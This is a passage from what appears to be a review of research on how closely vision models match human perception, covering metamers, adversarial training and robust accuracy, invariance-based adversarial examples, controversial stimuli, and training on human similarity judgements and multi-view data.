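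A fairer comparison uses seventeen similar classifiers that played no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. People's categories are evidently closer to one another's than to the classifiers'. But no search targeted an individual person, so there could still be images that only one person misreads.

### Whether the search method decides the result

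A search finds only a few of the many images that produce the same activity in a network as a given photograph, and a different search may find others. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014) reconstructed photographs from a network's activity using a search that favoured smooth images. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers were faithful, though fuzzier for deeper layers. When Feather and colleagues also favoured smooth images in generating AlexNet's metamers, people recognised more of them, but still fewer than the metamers of an adversarially trained AlexNet.

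*Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) compared three kinds of search. One was unconstrained in how the image looked, one was steered towards natural-looking images, and one was steered towards images that looked unlike the photograph. The table shows the percentage of results that software rated as closer to the photograph than to the noise the search started from.

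| Network | No preference | Natural-looking | Unlike the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0 | 16.3 | 0 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 51.0 | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| ResNet-18, standard | 0 | 17.0 | 0 |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 42.0 | 46.8 | 0.3 |

The scores in the last column are low partly because that search tried to maximise the same kind of software measure that then judged the results. The software is also stricter than people. For the search with no preference, people judged 99.5% of the images from the adversarially trained ResNet-50 to be closer to the photograph, while the software accepted only about 54%. Nanda and colleagues did not ask people to judge images from the other two searches.

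The choice of search therefore affects how good a network looks, so comparisons between networks are only fair if they use the same search. It does not affect the basic finding, because anyone can check that an unrecognisable image produces the same activity as a photograph, whichever search found it.

In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) looked for more distant images. Their method, Stretch and Squeeze, tries to keep one output of the network active, such as the one for "cup", while making the image as different as possible from the original, as measured at a chosen stage of processing. An image generator produces candidates, and the search repeatedly varies the best ones. Unlike the usual method, it does not need to calculate how each pixel affects the network, so researchers could in principle use it on brain cells. The resulting images are not metamers,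 because only one output has to stay active. In the first test, that output's activity still fell by 34% on average.

Twenty-five people sorted the images into 12 categories and recognised more of those from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than from a standard one. The gap narrowed when the search changed later stages, because the adversarially trained network's images became harder to recognise and the standard network's became easier. The next table shows how often other adversarially trained networks, whose results closely followed people's, recognised these images and ordinary metamers.

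| Network | Stage | Metamers (%) | Stretch and Squeeze (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Pixels | 98.9 | 22.4 |
| Standard | Middle | 88.3 | 25.6 |
| Standard | Late | 12.1 | 63.6 |
| Adversarially trained | Pixels | 98.9 | 93.6 |
| Adversarially trained | Middle | 98.5 | 85.7 |
| Adversarially trained | Late | 99.0 | 88.8 |

Adversarial training seems to solve the problem for this network when only metamers are tested. But Stretch and Squeeze, which explores images much further from the original, finds more images that other observers misread.

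The 12.1% for late metamers of the standard network is unreliable because the search evidently failed to produce close matches. Tausani and colleagues measured an average distance of 357 units between these metamers and their photographs at that stage, nearly as large as the distance between two photographs from the same category (385). The corresponding distances for the adversarially trained network were 8 and 239. Feather and colleagues' checks are meant to exclude such failed searches.

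Another objection is that no camera will ever produce a noise-like metamer. That matters a lot for practical use, but little for judging whether a network is a good model of human vision. Milder cases do occur among ordinary pictures. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched two existing image collections for pairs that CLIP represents almost identically (a similarity above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum) but DINOv2 represents quite differently (below 0.6). Some of these pairs have obvious visual differences. They come from a deliberate search of large collections, so they do not show how common such cases are.

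Someone could also create natural-looking cases on purpose. Salman and colleagues altered photographs in ways people could not see, but that made a vision encoder's output nearly match its output for a completely different photograph.

### Searches guided by people

*Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (Raina, Leite and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for producing metamers for people instead of models. The system generates a new scene from a blurred version of the original and sharp detail from the places where a viewer looked. Participants judged whether each generated scene was the same as the original, and said that some were. Researchers could use those scenes to test whether a model also ignores the differences that people miss.

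In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) used people's answers to guide the search. They altered photographs in directions taken from an early, a middle and a late layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Eight people saw the original and the altered image in random order, for 200 milliseconds each and away from the centre of their gaze. They then saw one of the two again and chose which it matched. Two correct answers in a row made the next alteration weaker, and one error made it stronger. This procedure settles at the strength where people are right about 70.7% of the time, because the chance of two correct answers in a row is then about one half (0.707² ≈ 0.5).

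Alterations based on the early layer had to change the image more before people noticed them, by all four measures of image difference the team used. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network's early processing is less like people's than its later processing is.

This result is compatible with the finding that metamers become unrecognisable at late stages, although the two seem to conflict. An early stage keeps almost everything in the image, so its metamers look like the photograph, but it also registers differences too slight for people to see. A late stage can discard information that people need to recognise the image. *MAME* also covers only small changes to texture-like features in a single network, and adversarial training had already made that network's late metamers unusually recognisable.

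### Vision-language models

No published study seems to have made metamers of a VLM that answers in text and asked people to recognise them. The closest studies tested only part of such a model or used a different method. Tausani and colleagues applied Stretch and Squeeze to a vision encoder trained with CLIP's method and to an ordinary vision transformer. Other networks recognised the CLIP encoder's images slightly more often than the ordinary transformer's, but no people took part.

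*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) describes an experiment on Gemma 3 4B, a small VLM. The researchers recorded the activity that a word such as "Jupiter" produced at one layer, then used a search to generate an image whose activity pointed in the same direction. They asked another model what the image showed. Without a hint about the category, that model reliably recognised only images of animals. This does not show excessive invariance, because the target was a word, not a photograph. The paper also notes that an unrecognisable image may only mean that the search failed.

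In a full metamer test of a VLM, the metamer would have to match the photograph in everything that the vision encoder passes on, which in Qwen3-VL includes features from three depths. If the match were exact, the language model would respond to any question in the same way for both images. People might well recognise such metamers, because some encoders output more numbers than the image contains. For example, an encoder that divides a 224 × 224 image into 256 patches and outputs 1,024 numbers for each patch produces 262,144 numbers, while the image contains 150,528.

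The language model probably discards much more as it forms an answer. An experimenter could show a VLM a picture of a dog and ask how many legs it has, then generate a new image that matches only the activity from which the model produces the number, and check whether people count the same number of legs.

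## Classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes

Adversarial training makes a network's metamers easier for people to recognise, but its main purpose is to make classifiers resist adversarial perturbations, which are small pixel changes chosen to fool them. People ignore these changes too, so a classifier that resists them seems more human-like. However, the training treats every image within a fixed pixel distance of a training image as showing the same thing, and people don't judge pictures by pixel distance.

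### What robust accuracy measures

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Researchers scale these numbers to run from 0 to 1 and measure the distance between an image and an altered copy in three main ways.

| Distance | What it measures |
|---|---|
| L0 | How many pixels differ |
| L2 | The square root of the sum of the squared differences |
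| L∞ | The largest single difference |

All the images within a distance ε (epsilon) of a given image form a "ball" around it, and ε limits how much the image can change. A common limit for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten categories, is 8/255 in L∞, which means every number in the image can change by up to about 3% of its range.

A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly throughout their balls. If *y* is the correct label for image *x* and f(x) is the classifier's answer, the image counts only if

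f(x + δ) = y for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Evaluators can't test every allowed change to an image, so they run several strong searches for one that produces a wrong answer. They count the image as robust if every search fails. The resulting score is an upper limit on the classifier's true robustness, because a better search might succeed. For some classifiers, researchers can prove that no allowed change alters the answer, and they call these classifiers certified.

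Adversarial training builds the same requirement into learning. For each training image, the software looks for the change within the budget that most increases the classifier's error, then adjusts the classifier to reduce its error on the changed image. In symbols, the training chooses the classifier's parameters θ to minimise the average, over all training images, of

max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

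where L is the error. The effect is large. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe an ordinary classifier that gets 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images right but has a robust accuracy of 0%. The best adversarially trained classifier from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, scored 93.68% on unaltered images and 73.71% for robust accuracy.

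Stability alone is worth little because, as Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, a classifier that gives the same answer to every image resists all possible changes. Robust accuracy excludes this case by also requiring the right answer. But it uses the right answer for the original photograph for every image within the allowed pixel distance, which assumes that people would give all those images the same label.

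### Two meanings within one ball

Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "invariance-based adversarial example" for an image altered to exploit a classifier's excessive invariance. They set no limit on how much the image could change. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such images inside the ball, where they conflict directly with robust accuracy. If people see different things in two images from the same ball, a classifier that gives the same answer throughout the ball must be wrong about at least one of them, whatever its design.

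One example is a handwritten 3 from MNIST, a collection of grey 28 × 28 images of digits. Changing 20 of its 784 pixels turns it into a 5. A classifier whose answer always stays the same when up to 20 pixels change has to label both images as a 3.

The same thing can happen when every pixel may change by a limited amount. Suppose the background is 0, the ink is 1 and the L∞ budget is 0.4. Someone can then edit a picture of a 1 by raising the blank pixels to 0.4 wherever a 4 would have its other strokes. People see a 4 with some pale lines. Suppose also that a classifier first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, with a cut-off of 0.5. It resists most changes smaller than 0.5, so its robust accuracy is high. But the rounding also erases the pale lines, so the classifier answers "1".

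A smaller budget would exclude the altered digit. Let ε* be the distance from an image to the nearest one that people would label differently. A budget above ε* forces the classifier to ignore a change that matters, while a budget below ε* leaves out many changes that don't, such as moving the whole digit sideways, which can alter many pixels. For a picture of a 3, a single budget could cover every harmless change and no others only if all other pictures of a 3 were closer to it than any picture of another digit. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure with this property is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had one could label each new image by its nearest example.

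They call this a fundamental trade-off, but only too large a budget guarantees that a classifier meeting the robustness requirement will make errors. If the budget is too small, the classifier may still handle larger changes correctly, but the robustness score doesn't test them.

### People's labels for altered digits

To find out how often the problem arises, Tramèr and colleagues used software to alter 100 randomly chosen MNIST digits to resemble other digits. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label.

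| Budget | Altered by | People's label changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L0, about 26 pixels on average when successful | Software | 55 |
| L∞, 0.3 | Software | 21 |
| L∞, 0.3 | Hand | 26 |
| L∞, 0.4 | Software | 37 |
| L∞, 0.4 | Hand | 88 |

People's labels for unaltered digits never changed in this sense. The large difference between changes made by software and by hand at 0.4 suggests that the software missed many meaningful changes within that limit, so its success rates probably underestimate how often such changes are possible.

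The researchers next tested classifiers on the software's successful alterations. The table shows how often each classifier gave the same new label as people.

| Classifier | L0 (%) | L∞, 0.3 (%) | L∞, 0.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 80 | 33 | 51 |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ budget 0.3 | 56 | 0 | 16 |
| Adversarially trained, L2 budget 2 | 27 | 5 | 19 |
| Binary-ABS, another robust design | 47 | 0 | 8 |

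The robust classifiers do worse than the ordinary one in every column. But the middle column covers only about 21 images, and the ordinary classifier's 33% is seven of them, so it also misses most of these changes. The 2019 version of the study reported lower scores for the ordinary classifier, 54% instead of 80% for L0 and 0% instead of 33% for L∞ at 0.3, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on which ordinary classifier the researchers use.

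Stronger evidence comes from a series of networks that the team trained with the same design but different L∞ budgets, from 0 to 0.4. The larger the budget, the less often the network agreed with people about the altered digits. Even budgets below 0.1 lowered agreement compared with no adversarial training.

The clearest case is a certified classifier with a proven accuracy of at least 87% for L∞ changes of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the software had altered within this limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time. On the 50 that the researcher had altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing among ten digits. These agreement rates are almost exactly the shares of images to which people still gave the original label (63% and 12%). The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the classifier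 keeps the original label even when people have switched to a new one.

Such classifiers still do well on ordinary MNIST digits because these are centred, upright and mostly pure black and white, so crude cues work better on them than on digits in general. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, and small changes in brightness hardly affect it. When Tramèr and colleagues also shifted and rotated the training digits slightly, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than the ordinary classifier.

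### From digits to photographs

Researchers could train classifiers to resist changes this large only on MNIST. Classifiers for photographs are trained to resist much smaller changes, which limits how far the argument applies. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph in which a pineapple has replaced a goldfinch, an L2 change of 19, and another in which a strawberry has replaced a hermit crab, a change of 22. Random noise of the same size doesn't change what people see. In a similar pair from the 2019 paper, replacing a tennis ball with a strawberry is a slightly smaller change (23.2) than one that is almost invisible (24.3).

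These examples show that L2 distance is a poor measure of meaning, but they don't show that existing ImageNet classifiers are too invariant, because the changes are much larger than the usual budgets. A common L∞ budget for ImageNet is 4/255. A 224 × 224 colour photograph contains 150,528 pixel values, so this budget allows an L2 change of at most (4/255) × √150,528, or about 6.1. A common L2 budget for training is 3.

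For the tiny photographs in CIFAR-10, the usual limit on pixel changes, 8/255, allows some changes that alter what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 altered test images, out of 10,000, that their best classifier got wrong at this limit. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled them. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer fitted their original label. For 39% of these, most of the human raters chose the same label as the classifier, for example because a horse had come to look like another animal.

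In these roughly 280 cases, the classifier agreed with people, but its answer was counted as an error. A classifier with perfect robust accuracy would have to keep the original label and disagree with people. There may be more such cases, because nobody looked for meaningful changes to the 7,371 images on which this classifier kept the original label.

The researchers estimate that people would score 90.46% on the whole altered test set, assuming they got all 7,371 images that the classifier got right. Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises the classifier's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The human estimate is rough because it comes from three raters, all of whom worked on the study. Judging by the published averages, people recognised only about 85% to 89% of the same photographs before they were altered, so the perturbations probably don't account for all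 727 invalid images.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) measured how much change people tolerate in larger photographs. The study used versions of ResNet-50 to find small changes to photographs from nine broad ImageNet categories, such as dog, bird and crab. It had 119 participants and showed each image for 200 milliseconds. Changes found with an ordinary ResNet-50 hardly affected people's answers, even at an L2 budget of 30. But changes of the same size found with a network adversarially trained at a budget of 3 led people to abandon the original category about 90% of the time. Longer viewing, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference.

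A change of size 30, spread evenly over the image, alters each pixel value by about 20/255, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. The change is small by those standards, but it is ten times the budget that the network was trained to resist. Compared with a second network of the same kind, people also needed a change about twice as large before their answers shifted to the same extent. So at current budgets for large photographs, adversarially trained classifiers still react to changes that people ignore. The conflict that Tramèr and colleagues found with digits is mainly a reason not to keep raising the budget.

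### How many images a classifier calls "cat"

Robust accuracy covers only the neighbourhood of real photographs. Salvatore and colleagues examined the rest of the space of possible images, most of which look like noise. They define a classifier's "perceptual manifold" for a category *c* as the set of all images that it assigns to *c* with high confidence:

{x : p(c | x) > 0.9}.

To sample this set, they start from random noise and adjust it until the classifier's confidence passes 0.9. They then measure in how many directions the samples vary, using the participation ratio:

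d_PR = (Σλ_j)² / Σλ_j²,

where λ_j is the variance of the samples along the *j*-th of a set of perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3²/3 = 3. If the three variances are 8, 1 and 1, it is 10²/66, or about 1.5, because one direction dominates.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. The samples that an ordinary classifier confidently labels "cat" have a participation ratio, a measure of dimension, of about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of cats. A second measure, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gives at least 500 for the classifier and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, the participation ratio is over 130,000 out of 150,528 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and about 20 for photographs of a single category. Because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, the researchers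 call this mismatch between people and machines "exponential misalignment".

They propose that it explains why tiny perturbations work. If the "cat" set extends in nearly every direction, every picture of a dog or an aeroplane must be close to some part of it. In a simplified model, the set is an ellipsoid with *d* dimensions placed at random in a space of *D* dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then approximately

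(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where *R* is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The radii in their simulation range from 6 to 30, which makes *R* about 19.3. With D = 3,072, the formula gives a squared distance of about 509 for d = 20, nearly the same as between two random images (512). For d = 3,060, it gives about 13. The formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, which makes it too low at this end; the researchers put the distance to a full-dimensional ellipsoid at about 50.

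The drop from about 500 to 50 supports the general idea, but 50 is still much larger than real perturbations. An L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows a squared distance of at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3, so it could not turn a dog into a "cat" if the nearest "cat" were at a squared distance of 50.

The team ran the same test on CLIP, counting an image as a confident match if its similarity to "a photo of a cat" was at least 0.6. For 32 × 32 inputs, the participation ratio was about 2,650. At full size, with prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom", it exceeded 135,000. It was just as high for a string of random letters, and all the samples looked like noise. Real photographs usually reach a similarity of only about 0.3, so they aren't in the set. CLIP therefore gives its highest scores to images that mean nothing to people. The result for random letters suggests that the participation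 ratio depends more on how easily a search can steer CLIP than on anything it has learned about cats or bedrooms.

If high dimensionality makes classifiers vulnerable to small perturbations, more robust classifiers should have lower-dimensional sets that lie further from random images. Salvatore and colleagues confirmed both predictions across 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found the same trends on ImageNet. The most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, still far above that of photographs. One network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced recognisable pictures of a horse, a dog and a deer from noise, in categories where its ratio was between 80 and 140. Another, with 43.21% robust accuracy and ratios from about 1,400 to 3,000, produced unrecognisable images.

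The two predictions are partly linked. Every search starts from noise, which varies equally in all directions, so samples that the search has barely changed keep a high participation ratio. A classifier that requires bigger changes will therefore show both a greater distance and a lower ratio, whatever the shape of its "cat" set. The 0.9 threshold is also stricter for robust classifiers, which typically reach 60% to 70% confidence on real test images, while ordinary ones often exceed 95%. As a result, it keeps only the robust classifiers' most extreme images. Nobody has yet lowered the dimension directly to see whether robustness follows, so adversarial training may change both without one causing the other.

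### Natural images as a stand-in for human concepts

Salvatore and colleagues did not ask people which images they would call cats, so they used existing photographs of cats for the comparison. People would also apply the word to many other images, including blue cats, cats in mosaic and cats seen through a snowstorm. The study therefore compares every image the classifier would accept with only some of the images people would accept.

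The participation ratio can depend heavily on which images are measured. Suppose someone made many thousands of copies of one cat photograph and added different faint random noise to each. People would call every copy a cat. Because the copies differ only in their noise, which varies about equally in all directions, their participation ratio would be close to 3,072. By this measure, the human concept of a cat would have at least as many dimensions as the classifier's. The figure of 10 measures how photographs of cats vary, and 3,060 measures how noise varies after a search has adjusted it. Neither figure measures the whole set of images that an observer would call "cat".

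A fairer test would give people and classifiers the same samples. The existing samples already show the most important difference without any measure of dimension. Ordinary classifiers are at least 90% sure that certain images show cats, where people would see only noise. Samples from the most robust networks show recognisable animals instead, which is similarly good evidence that adversarial training brings some classifiers closer to people, at least for a few categories.

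### Images on which robust classifiers disagree

Noise-like samples are a flawed test of human likeness, because classifiers learn to tell cats from dogs, not cats from meaningless images. Reznik and colleagues' 1,008 images, described earlier, avoid this problem because they contain object-like forms. Researchers call such images controversial stimuli because two models classify them differently, so people's answers can show which model is more human-like.

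To make each image, the team searched for an input to an image generator that led two of the four classifiers to favour different categories out of a set of eight. They kept three images for each combination of the six classifier pairs and 56 ordered category pairs. Ten people judged each image. Each participant judged 168 images and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

As explained earlier, the four classifiers had to average about 50% agreement with people on these images. One of them could still have scored far higher than the others, but none did. If one had matched people on 86% of its images, each of the other three would have matched people on only 14% of the images it shared with that classifier, and would have scored about (14 + 50 + 50)/3, or 38%, overall. A simulation by Reznik and colleagues confirms that such a high score was possible. When simulated people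 followed one classifier's preferences, that classifier scored between 85.5% and 87.9%.

A participant's answer matched the majority choice of the other nine people who saw the image 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not simply too ambiguous to judge. When participants said they were certain, this rose to about 93%, yet no classifier agreed with those answers more than 52.6% of the time.

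The four classifiers agreed with people more often on images that the search had not aimed at them. On images built to divide the other three, each agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. The 17 classifiers not used to make the images agreed with people 60.7% to 73.2% of the time, with an average of 67.3%. Guessing would give 50%, and people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time, so the 17 classifiers' average was a little over half as far above chance as people's agreement.

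The 17 classifiers agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, no more often than they agreed with people. This suggests that they do not share one way of sorting these images. Much of their mismatch with people seems specific to each network, as it was for metamers.

These figures probably overstate how often robust classifiers and people disagree about ordinary photographs, because the team searched for images on which such classifiers disagree with each other. Every classifier in the study had adversarial training, so the study cannot show whether that training raised or lowered agreement with people.

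### Where adversarial training helps and where it does not

Reznik and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that does include that comparison. In 2020, Tal Golan and two colleagues built controversial images for classifiers of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. When an ordinary classifier disagreed with an adversarially trained one, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained one. When two adversarially trained classifiers disagreed, people often couldn't recognise anything in the images.

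Gaziv and colleagues also found that changes made with an adversarially trained network could disrupt people's answers and, at a budget of 30, steer them towards a category chosen in advance, for instance from dog to crab or bird. People picked the intended category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Changes made with an ordinary network had no such effect, nor did blending in a real photograph of the intended category within the same budget. The adversarially trained network must have learned something about which features make a picture look like a crab to people.

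This fits with the poor results on controversial images because the two experiments test different things. Gaziv and colleagues found the image changes that most affect a network's classifications and tested whether they also affect people's. A network can pass this test if the changes that make a picture more lion-like to the network, such as adding a mane, also make it more lion-like to people. But when a picture contains both a mane and a set of wheels, the network may still weight the two features quite differently from people, and controversial images expose this error. Adversarial training does little to prevent it, since it fixes the classifier's answer only within a short distance of each training photograph and doesn't determine where the boundary between "lion" and "race car" should run beyond that.

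A network can pass the test in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes* and still ignore changes that people notice. The experiment starts from changes that a network responds to, so it cannot find those that only people notice. Finding them requires altered images like the digits, where people's answers determine which changes count.

In at least one respect, adversarial training makes networks less like people. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) describes an experiment that added noise of varying fineness to photographs to find which levels of detail people and networks use to recognise objects. People rely on a band one octave wide, meaning that its finest detail is twice as fine as its coarsest. Noise outside that band hardly affects them. The networks' band was two to four times as wide, so they were vulnerable to coarse and fine noise that people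 ignored. Adversarial training made the networks more accurate on images altered to fool them, but it widened the band further.

### Robustness scores and agreement with people

Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust accuracy (accuracy under attack), which public leaderboards use to rank classifiers, also predicts how closely a classifier agrees with people. For their 17 additional classifiers, they correlated two measures of agreement with people, one of which took confidence into account, with each network's size, ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy. The six rank correlations ran from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was statistically significant.

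With 17 classifiers, a correlation has to reach about 0.49 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. All 17 came from near the top of a leaderboard, with robust accuracies between about 39% and 61%. A wider range that included ordinary classifiers might well show a positive correlation, because people agreed more with adversarially trained classifiers than with ordinary ones in the 2020 experiment. But among classifiers that have already had such training, there is no sign that choosing the one with the highest robustness score also gives the best agreement with people.

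## Bringing models closer to human perception

Adversarial training keeps a classifier's answer the same within a certain pixel distance of each photograph, regardless of how people perceive the changes. Other approaches draw on human perception. Some researchers train models on people's judgements of which objects are alike, and others on views of a scene from several positions, like those a person sees while walking around. Others measure how much distortion people can tolerate and require a model to tolerate at least as much.

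### Training on judgements of similarity

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees pictures of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. For the THINGS dataset, 12,340 people made 4.7 million such choices among pictures of 1,854 objects. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) uses these choices to develop AligNet, a method for making vision encoders organise objects more the way people do.

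An encoder can do the same task. It turns each image into a list of numbers, and the similarity *s* of two images is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. The probability that images *i* and *j* belong together, which makes *k* the odd one out, is

P = exp(s_ij) / [exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk)].

Suppose the similarity is 2 between a dog and a wolf, 0.5 between the dog and a car, and 0 between the wolf and the car. The odd one out is then the car with 74% probability, the wolf with 16% and the dog with 10%.

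A single choice does not show how close the decision was, so the team first used a statistical model to estimate how people would divide over each triplet. They then took a version of SigLIP as a "teacher" and, leaving its encoder unchanged, learned a linear transformation of its output that brought its probabilities for each choice closer to those estimates. Afterward, the teacher's choices matched people's 61.7% of the time, up from 44.2%. Guessing gives 33.3%, and the human noise ceiling is 66.7%.

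THINGS has too few pictures to train a large encoder directly. When the team tried, the encoders nearly always became worse at learning ImageNet categories from a single example. They therefore had the teacher label many more images. Software sorted about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters based on the teacher's output, then repeatedly drew two photographs from one cluster and one from another. The teacher supplied the three probabilities for each of 10 million triplets. Finally, the team trained other encoders, the "students", to reproduce these probabilities. For each triplet, the training reduces

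Σ p log(p / q),

where *p* is the teacher's probability for each of the three choices and *q* is the student's. The sum is zero only when the two agree. A penalty on large changes to the student's parameters helps it keep what it had already learned.

To test the students, the team collected new choices from 473 people on three kinds of triplet. Coarse triplets show images from three categories, fine triplets show three images from one category, and boundary triplets show two images from one category and a third from another. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which a model made the same choice as most people, before and after training. The figures come from the 2024 preprint by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, which has the same title and more detailed results.

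| Observer | Coarse, before | Coarse, after | Fine, before | Fine, after | Boundary, before | Boundary, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on ImageNet | 36.1 | 67.7 | 46.0 | 60.0 | 88.7 | 94.0 |
| SigLIP, small version | 46.9 | 68.5 | 53.4 | 60.9 | 82.0 | 93.8 |
| DINOv1 | 52.4 | 65.7 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 90.1 | 94.0 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 | 68.6 | 57.7 | 62.2 | 89.7 | 93.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.3 | – | 61.3 | – | 89.9 | – |
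| One person | 61.9 | – | 65.9 | – | 89.2 | – |

The training helped most with coarse triplets, on which the ordinary ViT-B had done little better than guessing. It also raised the correlation between a model's uncertainty about a coarse triplet and the time people took to answer, from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5.

The "one person" row shows how often one participant agrees with the majority of the others. A model can exceed that just by learning the typical answer, so the students' higher scores on coarse and boundary triplets do not make them more human-like than people. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that Gemini 2.5 Pro scores well below their students, but on coarse and boundary triplets it agrees with the majority about as often as one person does, without any training on THINGS.

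### Which changes the judgements teach a model to ignore

The training also improved results on ordinary vision tasks. When Muttenthaler and colleagues tested how well encoders learned new categories from one labelled example each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 cases. It also rose for every model on BREEDS, a set of tests in which a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognise poodles. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points and by as much as 9.5.

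Human judgements account for only part of this improvement. As a control, the team trained students on labels from the original SigLIP, without the transformation fitted to people's choices. These students matched people much less closely in the odd-one-out task but came close to the AligNet students at learning from one example. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement in one-example learning comes from copying a strong teacher, and that the human data add a small but consistent gain. The BREEDS results are better evidence that the human data help, because even the teacher improved after training on its own labels.

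AligNet helped least with distorted images. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose by 1.8 points on average, but the SigLIP models became slightly worse. The preprint also reports a test based on people's judgements of which of two distorted image patches looks closer to the original. Every score changed by less than two points, and some fell. The researchers do not expect AligNet to help when distortion causes the mistake.

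This makes sense because people judged how similar different objects are, such as whether a dog is more like a wolf than a car, rather than how changes to an image affect similarity. THINGS has one picture of each object, so nobody had to decide whether a blurred dog belongs with a sharp one.

The training may still teach some useful invariance indirectly. The ordinary ViT-B placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds, and training moved them closer to other animals. A model that groups lizards with other animals should depend less on the leaves behind a lizard. But the training also moves images of the same category closer together, which could make a five-legged dog harder to tell from a four-legged one. The team did not test for such excessive invariance.

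The odd-one-out task could teach a model about image changes if the three pictures were versions of the same thing. For example, people could see a dog, the same dog blurred, and the same dog with a fifth leg, and pick the one that shows a different body. A model trained on their choices could learn to ignore the blur and notice the extra leg.

### Learning from many viewpoints

MOCHI, a benchmark that Bonnen, Fu and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (2024), does this for changes in viewpoint. Each trial uses three pictures. Two show the same object from different angles, and the third shows a different object. In some trials participants pick the odd one out, and in others they see one picture and pick its match from the other two.

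The benchmark has over 2,000 sets of three pictures, and more than 500 people completed 35,000 trials. Some pictures show everyday things such as chairs and lamps. Others show nameless, invented shapes, so participants cannot solve the trials by recognising the object. In one group, the objects float in front of unrelated backgrounds, such as a chair in the sky above mountains. In another, both objects belong to the same category and have no surface texture, so participants have to rely mostly on shape.

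Finding the odd one out is a fairer test of invariance than judging whether two pictures show the same thing, because a tendency to answer "same" doesn't help. The observer has to ignore the change of viewpoint and notice the change of object in the same trial.

Bonnen and colleagues rescale accuracy linearly so that guessing scores 0% and a perfect result scores 100%. People averaged 78%, which corresponds to about 85% correct answers in the odd-one-out version. The best model, the largest version of DINOv2, scored 44%, even after the researchers trained a small classifier on similar trials to read its output. CLIP models averaged 29%. Making DINOv2 thirteen times as large raised its score by only 12 points.

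People need time to do this well. Bonnen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who saw such pictures for less than a tenth of a second did about as badly as the models. With more time, people move their eyes between the pictures and compare corresponding parts.

### A model that matches people on MOCHI

*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) tested four models that compare pictures in a similar way. In training, these models see several photographs of one scene from different positions and learn to predict spatial information, such as where each camera was and how far away each point is. People get comparable information from having two eyes and feeling their own movements. The training does not include object names or odd-one-out trials.

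One of the four, VGGT, also learns to say how reliable each of its distance estimates is. Leaving out a term that keeps neighbouring estimates smooth, it minimises

c × e − α log c

for each pixel, where *e* is the error in the estimated distance, *c* is the model's confidence and α is a constant. If the model expects an error of *e*, the best choice is c = α/e, so an error twice as large should halve its confidence. Two pictures of the same object help the model work out distances, whereas pictures of different objects do not fit together. Confidence should therefore be higher for a matching pair.

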